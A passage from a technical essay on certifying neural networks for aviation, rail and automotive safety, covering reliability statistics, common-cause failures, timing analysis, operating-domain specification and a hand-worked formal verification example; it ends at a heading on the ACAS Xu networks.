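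A claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, with 90% prior confidence in 10⁻¹⁰, still requires about 830 million failure-free hours. The method can make a borderline test programme feasible, but the highest targets remain impractical to test.

The 90% also has to be justified. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much confidence a developer's track record supports. If a process has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an assessor with no other knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so eight successes would justify 90%. But a success here means a network whose failure probability really was below 10⁻⁵, and showing that by testing would take 300,000 trials without a failure for each of the eight networks.

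The published theorems also require independent trials, a network that does not change and a constant operational profile, meaning that each kind of input keeps turning up as often as before. Zhao and colleagues list justifying these assumptions as an open challenge. They report that some researchers believe dependence between trials matters little when failures are very rare, but add that this needs more study.

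For ordinary software, the most powerful prior belief is the one Rushby used, that the program may be perfect. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind the 2020 framework, doubt that a possibly perfect network exists for any real-world task, because failures are too easy to find. Without the belief that a network may be perfect, an assessor has to use weaker priors like the one in the example.

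### Generalisation bounds

A network's generalisation error is the probability that it gives a wrong answer on an input drawn at random from its conditions of use. If every wrong answer counts as a failure, this is the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Machine-learning theory provides generalisation bounds, which limit how far the generalisation error is likely to exceed the error on a set of examples.

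When the examples are a fresh test set, the calculation is simple. A result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent samples that keep the measured error within a tolerance ε of the true error, except with probability δ:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a tolerance of 0.012 and a δ of one in a thousand, this comes to about 26,400 samples. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number. Developers also have to keep the test set out of the design work. If they try 50 networks on the same test set and keep the best, that network's score partly reflects luck on those images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, warns that such comparisons can invalidate the guarantee unless they are carefully controlled.

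A more ambitious kind of bound would use the training examples themselves and so save the cost of a large test set. Here the network has already adapted to the examples, so the bound must hold for every network that training could have produced. In its simplest form, the bound on the gap between training error and true error is

gap ≤ √[(ln *N* + ln(2/δ)) / (2*n*)]

where *N* is the number of possible networks. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each can take 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, so ln *N* is about 22 million. With a million training images, the formula says that the gap is no more than 3.3. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound is true and useless. Bringing it down to 0.01 would take about 110 billion images.

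Theorists have tighter formulas that account for how simple the trained network is. However, Bensalem and colleagues observe that the theoretical analysis has had to use models, such as linear ones, that are much simpler than the networks engineers use. In practice, a certifier would rely on the test-set bound, which is based on ordinary sampling. This bound holds only if the inputs in service come from the same distribution as the test images, so Cima and colleagues call for monitoring in operation to detect inputs that do not.

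### From an aircraft target to a network target

A target such as 10⁻³ failures per flight hour applies to an aircraft function. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to convert such a target into a limit on a network's errors. Its example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The pilots remain responsible for seeing the sign, so a missing or false warning counts as a minor failure condition.

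The calculation runs as follows:

1. The target for the whole warning function is 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to combinations of causes, allots the learned component a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.
3. An average flight passes two such signs, so the component may fail to confirm a sign at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of the time.
4. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the component confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6. The component therefore fails if the network misses 7 or more.
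5. If the misses are independent and each has probability *p*, the binomial formula gives the chance of 7 or more. It reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, to leave a margin.

If the network misses one image in ten, the chance of failure is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the network can apparently serve a function that is allowed to fail at most twice in 10,000 attempts.

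The weak point is the last step's assumption that misses on different images are independent. At 30 knots, with three seconds for the pilot to react and 85 metres between the aircraft and the sign, the network has little more than a second to process its 12 images, so they will look nearly alike. A network that detects nine signs in ten in every image, but never detects the tenth because it is faded, has a miss rate per image of exactly 0.1. It therefore meets the requirement, but it fails to confirm 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

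Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the binomial formula serves only to set requirements, which testers must verify on realistic sequences of images. This argument holds as long as testers also check the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ directly. By the 3/*n* rule, that would take 15,000 separate approaches to signs without one failure. The evidence would then come from these approaches, and the limit per image would be a useful design figure for the people training the network.

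### Redundancy and shared causes

Engineers have long built reliable systems from less reliable parts by using several at once. If three sensors each miss 1% of obstacles and their misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle with probability 0.01³, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a cause that blinds all three together, such as fog. That cause alone makes them all miss 0.1% of obstacles, and the independent part adds almost nothing:

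0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

The system is a thousand times more likely to fail than first calculated, because some misses have a shared cause. Engineers call these common-cause failures. Even if only one miss in 10,000 had a shared cause, the system's failure probability would be double the first estimate.

Some inputs are harder than others, so programs can fail together even without shared hardware or weather. Littlewood and Strigini explain that one program's failure on an input suggests that the input is difficult, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose that 90% of obstacles are easy and no network misses them, while each of three networks misses a tenth of the rest. Each network then misses 1% overall. Even if the three fail independently on any given obstacle, they all miss together with probability 0.1 × 0.1³, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the one in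 a million obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

Experiments on ordinary software support this. Butler and Finelli describe the best known, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, but the versions failed together so much more often than independent versions would that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Networks trained on the same labelled photographs have, if anything, more in common than programs that share only a specification.

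Testing cannot easily show whether the versions in a reliable system fail independently. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume independence and calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour.

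### Obstacle detection for driverless trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies redundancy to a driverless freight train on open track. The tolerable rate of missed obstacles is set at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3. The design has three modules, each with two cameras. A neural network analyses one camera's images and conventional image-processing software analyses the other's. A module reports an obstacle if either the network or the conventional software detects one, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track.

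They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, in line with published results for image classification. If the two channels are independent, a module misses 0.04², or 0.16%. The train meets an obstacle or a degraded image twice a day. A single module would then fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour by these inputs (the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵), which is far too often. Three independent modules give

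(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 300 times better than the target. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a system can be certified today for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h.

The conclusion depends on all six channels failing independently, but a pedestrian in dark clothing at dusk might cause them all to fail together. At two demands a day, the target allows the whole system to miss about 1.2 obstacles in a million. Since each channel misses 4%, the system would exceed the target if more than about one in 33,000 of a channel's misses were shared by all six.

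Gleirscher and colleagues address independence by giving the channels separate cameras, processors and power supplies, and by relying on the sensors to detect fog or snow and stop the train. To compare the two kinds of image analysis, they propose using an explanation method to mark the pixels each channel relied on, then applying a standard statistical test for a connection between the two sets of marks. But channels can rely on different pixels and still fail on the same obstacle. A statistical test on a feasible number of images would also have little chance of detecting a link as weak as one miss in 33,000.

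They also propose a way to look for kinds of obstacle that the network has never learned. They divide the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes, and testers draw random images of obstacles until they have covered every class. This is the coupon collector's problem, and with 1,000 equally common classes it takes about 7,500 draws on average. They then calculate how many more draws would probably reveal a further, unrecognised class if one existed. The method makes good use of the network's structure, but by the 3/*n* rule, testers still need about three million images to rule out, with 95% confidence, a class that accounts for one obstacle image in a million.

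*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), the wider project report, extends the favourable verdict to metro trains but judges high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now. No published failure figures exist for camera-based detection above 120 km/h. The calculation for freight trains also leaves out false alarms, although a design that brakes whenever any one of six channels detects something creates many opportunities for unnecessary stops.

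Germany's safe.trAIn project worked on driverless regional trains. When it began, there were no concrete standards or established development process for AI-based perception on railways, according to *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025). By the time it ended in March 2025, the partners had designed a safety architecture with requirements for each part, defined metrics and test criteria, written two project standards, and built a virtual test field that simulates realistic scenes to test the AI's robustness. These results are groundwork for a future approval and do not include a demonstrated failure rate to compare with the 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ from Bremen.

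Calculated rates in general warrant caution. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, told a workshop that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents "are so often wrong", and that this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

### The record of driverless cars

If testing before service is too short, a large fleet might supply the missing hours. The robotaxi company Waymo has published the largest such record, which covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes (841 fewer), regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

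Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse, a reduction of 55. These figures imply that its cars had about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. The 95% upper bound for three events is 7.75, so the true rate is probably below 2.9 serious crashes per 100 million miles, compared with about 21 for the human benchmark.

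This is good evidence that the cars crash less often than people do, but much weaker evidence for an absolute rate of the kind that aviation and railways use. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, they drove for about 13.6 million hours, and the upper bound on their rate of serious crashes is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, they would have to drive 60 billion miles without a serious crash, about 220 times the present total.

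Quartz (2026) reports two further limits that analysts have raised: the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and catastrophic crashes are too rare for the data to show much about them. The first limit reflects a general rule. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a figure for another environment. The miles were also driven by whole vehicles, with several kinds of sensor, running a succession of software versions. We cannot tell from them how often any one network failed, because another part of the car may have compensated.

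A more basic problem is that a certifier has to decide before this kind of evidence exists. The driverless miles could accumulate only after someone had let the cars onto the road without a driver. Cities could accept that risk street by street, but there is no comparable way to start small with an airliner's flight controls.

### Whether software should have a failure rate

Aviation does not give software a failure rate, even in fault trees, where engineers count hardware failures but leave out software errors. In the 1980s, the committee behind DO-178 looked at methods of estimating the probability of software errors and concluded that none deserved enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini unkindly paraphrased the committee's position as saying that a very low probability is required, nobody can prove that software achieves it, and so "some other, insufficient method of certification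 will be adopted".

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) described in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* how the argument had developed. Some engineers they respect think that putting probabilities on design faults is infeasible and that trying to do so tempts people to delude themselves. Others defend the existing standard on the grounds that proving 10⁻⁹ is infeasible. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down, and that a low confidence figure is useful information. They also deny that they set a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and faster computers have moved it, but this makes doubts about whether the test equipment judges the answers correctly more important.

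Both sides can agree that a software failure rate, for a trained network as much as for the cabin pressure alert, is the probability of receiving an input that makes the software fail. But engineers can reasonably hope that the alert contains no faults, whereas the sign detector has a measured error rate that may be as high as one image in ten. Leaving software out of the fault tree treats its failure probability as zero, which may be correct for the alert but is known to be far too low for the sign detector. Pai therefore includes the network's insufficient performance in the fault tree, describes this as a departure from conventional practice, and expects regulators to require something similar.

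In Rushby's formula, a perception network's probability of being imperfect is 1, or effectively 1. The result then depends only on how often the imperfect network fails. Nuclear regulators already assess software this way, and so they allow only modest reliability claims. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A network that matches a complete specification, such as the one that recommends cruising altitudes, may have a lower probability of being imperfect.

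Standards may still not require developers to measure a failure rate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all, so committees are unlikely to make it an explicit objective. A developer who only follows the standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk. If a learned component has a minor role and 3,000 representative hours without failure would support the target, developers have little excuse not to measure its failure rate. If the component's failure would be catastrophic, requiring a demonstrated rate of 10⁻⁹ would effectively ban it, unless the rest of the system is built to tolerate the network's failures.

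## Predictability: repeatable, timely and bounded behaviour

A failure rate describes a component's behaviour over many inputs. The engineers who design the rest of the system also need to know about each single output, such as when it will arrive and how far it can stray. People call all of this predictability, and those who disagree about whether neural networks are predictable often have different properties in mind:

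| Property | Meaning | Who needs it | How engineers show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same input always gives the same output | Testers and accident investigators, who must be able to reproduce a result | Fixed weights and a fixed order of arithmetic, confirmed by repeated runs |
| Timeliness | The output arrives within a known worst-case time | Designers of the functions that use the output | Analysis of the compiled program on its processor |
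| Semantics preservation | The installed program computes what the trained network computed | Certifiers, because much of their evidence concerns the trained network | Code that traces to a description of the network, and comparison of outputs |
| Stability | A small change in the input causes only a small change in the output | Control engineers, and testers who use one input to represent many | Formal proof, or tests with disturbed inputs |
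| Containment | The system detects or limits what the network does outside its ODD | Operators, who will sooner or later meet such conditions | A written ODD, monitors and limits on the output |
| Foreseeability | A person can tell in advance what the component will do | Pilots, drivers and other users | Trials in which users predict its behaviour |

A frozen neural network can be more deterministic than much ordinary software and meet deadlines more reliably, and engineers can copy it faithfully from one computer to another. Its behaviour can still be unstable, unbounded and impossible to predict.

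### Random training, fixed execution

A neural network's calculations are fixed once developers freeze its weights. The common claim that neural networks are non-deterministic confuses training with use. Chance plays a part in training, so two runs produce different networks, which may disagree about some images, but developers install only one of them.

Chatbots have probably added to the confusion. The network in a chatbot calculates a probability for each possible next word, and separate software then draws one at random. Developers can leave out this random step, which a runway detector does not need.

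Some networks have a memory, so giving them the "same input" means repeating the recent inputs as well as the current one. One of the networks that Valot and colleagues installed estimates a helicopter's weight from 16 successive sets of readings, so a tester who replays only the last set should not expect the same answer.

Determinism is a weak guarantee, because a deterministic function can still be hard to predict. The hash functions that websites use to scramble passwords are deterministic, but nobody can guess their output without running them, and changing one letter of the password gives a very different output.

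### How rounding can change an answer

A computer can break determinism through the order in which it adds numbers. Single precision, a common number format, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 10⁸, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10⁸ has no effect:

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both totals are 1. If a neuron with a bias of −0.5 received the computed totals, its ReLU would output 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

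A neuron may add thousands of products, and a new processor may divide that sum among its arithmetic units differently from the old one. Some graphics processors add the partial sums in whatever order they finish, so the output can vary between runs on the same machine. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the decision when two candidate answers almost tie.

Developers therefore have to decide how closely the installed program must match the trained network. Valot and colleagues define four levels of description, each of which adds detail to the one before:

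| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical formulas |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result does not fit in it |
| SL2 | The order of every elementary operation, and the approximations used for functions such as tanh |
| SL3 | How the hardware carries out each operation, including rounding, so that the outputs match to the last bit |

ONNX, a widely used file format for passing networks between tools, does not meet even SL1. For example, it does not define the result of 127 + 1 for signed 8-bit integers, whose maximum value is 127. A working group is writing a stricter version for safety-related uses.

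Reaching SL3 takes a lot of work, because developers must reproduce every choice in the training software and do so again when that software changes. They can instead use the error budget described earlier, which allows a small difference between the trained network and the program that implements it. For the helicopter weight estimator, the strictest requirement allowed a difference of 0.008. Over 4,288 test samples, the program on an embedded PowerPC processor never differed from the trained network by more than 0.0000007.

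Formats with fewer digits used more of the budget. A standard 16-bit floating-point format passed with a largest difference of 0.003. The bfloat16 format failed with a largest difference of 0.02 because it uses fewer of its 16 bits for precision.

This comparison needs no labels because the trained network supplies the reference answer. Developers can run it on any number of unlabelled images, so fidelity is much easier to test than accuracy. Valot and colleagues think comparing the versions only on the test set may not be enough, and suggest that future work could prove a limit on how much they differ.

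### Answers before a deadline

A program's worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest it can take on a given processor, over all inputs and starting conditions. WCET is easier to bound for a typical image network than for a route planner, because the network runs the same loops the same number of times for every image, while the planner may search for much longer on a hard problem than on an easy one.

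Other work on the same computer can still delay a network's answer. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran an image-classification network on a small computer that had to give an answer every 100 milliseconds. On the ordinary processor, the average answer took 14.5 milliseconds when the computer was otherwise idle, but 104 milliseconds when other programs were using the processor, memory, disk and radio. The slowest 1% of answers under this load took at least 165 milliseconds. The outputs were identical in all 30,000 runs on this processor, so a test of accuracy alone would not have detected the delays.

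The same computer's graphics processor was less repeatable but more timely. Its scores varied by up to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 99% of its answers arrived within 11 milliseconds even under load. Determinism and timeliness therefore need separate evidence. The two set-ups also used different software and number formats, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the hardware.

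Measuring run times can't establish the worst case, because the slowest run may be one that nobody has tried. Static analysis instead uses a tool that examines the compiled program, finds the possible paths through the code, bounds how many times each loop can repeat, models the processor's delays and calculates the longest total time. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) points out that the code inside common neural-network frameworks is often unsuitable for this analysis, and instead translates trained networks into simple C code that existing tools can analyse.

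ACETONE, a code generator from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and its partners, follows the same approach for aircraft. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) reports that the tool turns a detailed description of a frozen network into C code that preserves the network's semantics. Each layer becomes a short block of loops, the blocks run in a fixed order, and the program reserves its memory in advance. A reviewer can match each block to a layer in the description, and the OTAWA analysis tool can calculate the WCET.

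De Albuquerque Silva's *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems* reports early results for six networks, including two for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It gives worst cases for these two of about 29 million and 137 million processor cycles, or 0.03 and 0.14 seconds at a billion cycles a second. The generated code matched the first network exactly and differed from the second by at most 0.005.

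Image networks are far slower. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculated worst case of 29 billion cycles for a network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. That is 29 seconds at the same clock speed. The system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs had little more than a second to process 12 images.

Dividing the work among four processor cores then reduced the worst case by only 8%, because two early layers account for 83% of the total and the method could not split either one across cores. In the part of the network with parallel branches, the calculated saving was 46%.

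The cores also share one memory, so each may have to wait while another uses it. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues leave these delays out of their analysis and add a safety margin for them. When they ran the code on a real four-core chip, one layer took about 500,000 cycles in nine runs out of ten and much longer in the other. They had calculated the worst-case times for a different chip, because OTAWA does not support this one, so the measured times cannot be used to check the calculated ones. A certifier would want an upper limit on execution time for the processor that will fly, including the delays from interference between cores.

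### Faster hardware that engineers can follow

Image networks need so many multiplications that they often have to run on special chips called accelerators to be fast enough, as *Convolutions Predictable Offloading to an Accelerator* (2026) explains. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues think aviation is not yet ready to install accelerators. Speed matters even more when a system uses redundant networks. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) describes a proposal in which several different networks vote on the answer, and a vote that waits for every network takes at least as long as the slowest one.

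One way forward is an accelerator whose design anyone can inspect, such as the Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA), an open design for reconfigurable chips, which aircraft makers already use widely. VTA's original compiler, the program that turns a network into instructions for the accelerator, rearranged the network in so many ways that engineers had difficulty tracing the result. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) presents a new compiler that pads each matrix with zeros to a convenient size, cuts it into blocks (normally 16 by 16) and generates the instructions to multiply them. Reviewers can check the output of each step, and the compiler fixes the order of work in advance, which makes the timing more predictable.

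The VTA also avoids the rounding problem, because it multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in 32-bit integers. Integer addition gives the same answer in any order as long as the total fits, and the sum of up to 131,000 products always fits in 32 bits. Converting the trained weights to 8 bits changes the network, but only once, before installation, when developers can still measure the effect. So far, Faure-Gignoux and colleagues have demonstrated the compiler in simulators, on a small network called LeNet-5. They have not yet shown that larger networks will meet a deadline on a real chip.

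### Small changes with large effects

Stability has a precise form. A network is stable with constant *L* if

change in output ≤ *L* × largest change in any input

Every ReLU network with finite weights has such a constant, because its linear pieces join without gaps, but the constant may be too large to be useful. For example, suppose a neuron receives a greyscale picture with 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, multiplies each pixel by 0.1 or −0.1, and adds the results. Its *L* is 10,000 × 0.1, or 1,000. If every pixel changes by 0.01, which a person would hardly notice, the neuron's total can change by 10.

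That happens only if every pixel's change pushes the total in the same direction. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.1. Testers who add random noise to images will therefore tend to miss the worst case by a wide margin. Formal verification can sometimes prove that no small disturbance of a particular image causes it.

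Ordinary software also has abrupt changes in output. The cabin pressure alert is silent at 9,999 feet and sounds at 10,001, but engineers chose that threshold and testers know to check both sides of it. With a trained network, nobody knows in advance where a small change in input will sharply change the output.

### Writing down the operating conditions

Even a stable network is trustworthy only under the conditions its developers prepared it for, so they have to write those conditions down. EASA asks them to describe both the operational domain, which covers the conditions in which the whole system must work, and the operational design domain (ODD), which refines it for the learned component in enough detail to guide data collection. The car industry uses "ODD" for the whole vehicle, which can cause misunderstandings.

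EASA does not prescribe a format. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, propose a table adapted from a standard for automated driving. An invented extract for the runway-finding network might look like this:

| Group | Attribute | Status | Values | Expected distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
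| Scenery | Runway surface | Included | Asphalt or concrete | 70% asphalt, 30% concrete | Airport database |
| Environment | Visibility | Included | 5 km or more | As in the airports' weather records | Weather report |
| Environment | Snow on the runway | Excluded | Any | None | Runway report |
| Moving elements | Distance from the runway | Included | 0.5 to 3 nautical miles | Even | Satellite navigation |
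| Moving elements | Height above the runway | Included | 150 to 1,000 feet | As on normal approaches | Radar altimeter |
| Operating parameters | Camera exposure | Included | 1 to 10 milliseconds | As in test flights | Camera |

"Included" means that the network must work for every combination of included values. In an excluded condition, the system must either stay unused or switch off. Developers record the distribution because generalisation bounds depend on it and because they need it to check later whether the inputs in service still match.

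Attributes left out of the table matter as much as those in it, because Werner and colleagues assume that a missing attribute has no effect on the system. They require developers to check this assumption later. The extract above leaves out the colour of the grass beside the runway, which amounts to assuming that the colour makes no difference. That would be false for the network that had learned to rely on dry grass.

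### Checking that the data cover the ODD

Developers check that the dataset is complete, with examples from every part of the ODD, and representative, with those examples in the expected proportions. MLEAP, a research project for EASA, produced a guide to choosing methods for both checks and for handling corner cases, where several unusual conditions coincide.

A simple completeness check divides each attribute into bands and counts the images in each. This is easy for one attribute at a time, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with five bands each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, so a million images would leave at least 89% of them empty. Some of these combinations will be impossible, but someone has to decide which ones they are.

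Testers can settle for covering every pair of bands. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations, so there are only 1,125 cases to cover. But the images could then include wet runways at dusk, wet runways with snow along the edges, and snow-edged runways at dusk, without any image that has all three conditions.

The two aims can also conflict. If low sun on wet tarmac occurs on one approach in a hundred, a representative set of 10,000 approaches has only about 100 examples, and developers will want more. Adding them makes the set less representative, so its raw error rate no longer estimates the rate in service. Developers can keep a separate representative test set, or give the added examples less weight when they calculate the rate.

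### Inside every range and still unfamiliar

An aircraft on a normal approach descends a little over 300 feet per nautical mile, so training images from three miles out will be taken at about 950 feet, and those from one mile out at about 320 feet. An aircraft one mile out at 900 feet is within both ranges in the table, but its angle to the runway is about 8 degrees instead of 3. The network may never have been trained on such an image.

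EASA's guidance provides for this problem by letting the range of one parameter depend on the value of another. Developers could limit the permitted height at each distance, which would put the steep view outside the ODD, but they can set such limits only for the relationships they think of.

No list of attributes can describe everything in an image. An ODD might have 20 attributes, while even the small greyscale picture has 10,000 pixels. Two photographs can match on every attribute even if only one shows fresh lines of tar across the runway or the shadow of a new control tower. A person would call both ordinary daytime approaches, but the network computes its answer from the pixels, and the pixels of the photograph with the tar or shadow may be unlike anything in its training data.

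For the same reason, a system cannot determine that an input is familiar just by checking the ODD table during flight. Werner and colleagues also note that no sensor directly measures some of the attributes. Engineers can add a monitor that checks for unfamiliar images, and they can limit the output with a few lines of ordinary code. If that code caps steering commands at 5 degrees, the limit holds whatever the network computes, though a command may still steer in the wrong direction.

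Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, explain that a guarantee about a model carries over to the real system only if the assumptions connecting the two hold, such as a matching distribution. They surveyed 104 papers on software-controlled physical systems and found that researchers rarely state assumptions about the neural networks themselves. A certifier given such a guarantee should therefore ask for a list of its assumptions and evidence that each one holds in service.

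### What a person can foresee

A pilot can learn the cabin alert's behaviour from one sentence in a manual, but a pilot who knows a neural network's weights and error rate still cannot predict which runway it will miss.

Being able to predict a network's errors can matter as much as reducing them. Suppose one detector misses 2% of runways, always in fog, while another misses 1% with no pattern that anyone can describe. Pilots can switch off the first in fog and trust it the rest of the time. The second makes half as many errors, but pilots have to be ready for one on every approach.

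According to EASA's guidance, users need explanations of a system's outputs partly so that they can anticipate its behaviour. A direct test would be to show pilots situations they have not seen before, ask them what the system will do, and compare their predictions with its actual output. This would measure whether the pilots can predict its behaviour, regardless of how well they think they understand it.

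### Networks that keep learning

An adaptive system keeps changing its weights in service, but most of the evidence described so far depends on fixed weights. The same image may get a different answer a week later. There is no fixed trained network to compare with the installed one, and a failure-free run is evidence about weights that the system has since replaced. Timing is the least affected, because a learning step can also have a fixed amount of work and a worst-case time.

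Training data are also harder to control in an adaptive system. Developers can review the images they use for training, but an adaptive system may learn from whatever it encounters, without anyone checking that it learns the right answers. If each aircraft in a fleet of 100 learns separately, the operator will soon have 100 different networks. If one aircraft spends a year in the desert, its network could get worse at detecting wet runways, and perhaps nobody would notice until the aircraft next landed in the rain.

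The second issue of EASA's concept paper therefore applies only to models that are frozen at the time of approval. The proposal for a third issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, but developers can freeze a network trained this way too. To use experience from service without letting the network change in flight, they can collect the data, retrain the network on the ground, and submit the result for approval as a new frozen network.

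## Proving properties of a network by formal verification

Tests with random disturbances tend to miss the most harmful one, and nobody can test every disturbance. Formal verification replaces these tests with a mathematical argument about a whole set of inputs. The engineer supplies a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a property *P* that every output should have. A program called a verifier tries to prove that *f*(*x*) satisfies *P* for every *x* in *X*, or to find a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output violates *P*.

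For the small network that replaces the cabin pressure alert, *X* could be every cabin altitude above 15,000 feet, with high-airport mode on or off, and *P* could be that the score is positive, which makes the alert sound. The badly trained version, whose score is always −1, passed a test with full structural coverage, but a verifier would reject it at once because every input in *X* is a counterexample.

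### Global and local properties

The cabin alert property is global, meaning it covers a physical quantity over its whole relevant range. Engineers can write global properties when each input has a physical meaning, but a single pixel has no such meaning.

For images, researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They start from one image *x* with a known correct label and let *X* contain every image *x′* that is close to it:

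|*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*

*P* requires the network to label all of these images correctly. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, show why this matters with a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light. Changing one pixel to green makes a network classify the light as green.

### A proof worked by hand

The following network has two inputs and two neurons:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

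Suppose that both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and that engineers need a proof that *y* never exceeds 0.35.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network one step at a time. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 has the same bounds. Each ReLU therefore outputs between 0 and 0.2, so *y* is at most 0.4.

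That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The first neuron reaches 0.2 only when *x*₂ is 0.4, and the second only when *x*₂ is 0.6. Interval propagation treats the neurons separately, so it adds two maxima that cannot occur together.

Branch-and-bound tightens the result by splitting *X* into pieces and bounding each one. If *x*₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the first neuron outputs at most 0.2 and the second at most 0.1. If *x*₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.6, these limits swap. Either way, *y* is at most 0.3. The two pieces cover all of *X*, so the proof is complete.

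With *n* equal slices of *x*₂, the bound becomes 0.2 + 0.2/*n*. Proving a limit of 0.21 would take 20 slices, and no number of slices would bring the bound down to exactly 0.2. A verifier can get there by splitting on the neurons instead:

| Neurons switched on | Formula for *y* | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0.2 |
| Second only | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | 0.2 |
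| Both | 2*x*₁ − 1 | 0.2 |

The true maximum is 0.2. But splitting *n* neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, so verifiers are designed to split as few neurons as possible.

Better bounds help with this. If a neuron's total *h* can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, a straight line lies on or above its ReLU over the whole range:

ReLU(*h*) ≤ *u*(*h* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

Here *l* is −0.2 and *u* is 0.2, so the line is 0.5*h* + 0.1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives *y* ≤ *x*₁ − 0.3. The terms in *x*₂ cancel, and *x*₁ is at most 0.6, so this proves that *y* is at most 0.3 without any split. Linear bound propagation tracks shared inputs in this way through every layer.

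A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if it always reaches a correct answer, given enough time. Interval propagation alone is sound but incomplete, because it would have to return "unknown" for the limit of 0.35. Splitting on every uncertain neuron makes a verifier for ReLU networks complete, at least in exact arithmetic.

If the required limit were 0.15, the verifier could return the counterexample *x*₁ = 0.6, *x*₂ = 0.5, where *y* is 0.2. Anyone can check that answer by running the network once, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check.

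### The ACAS Xu networks

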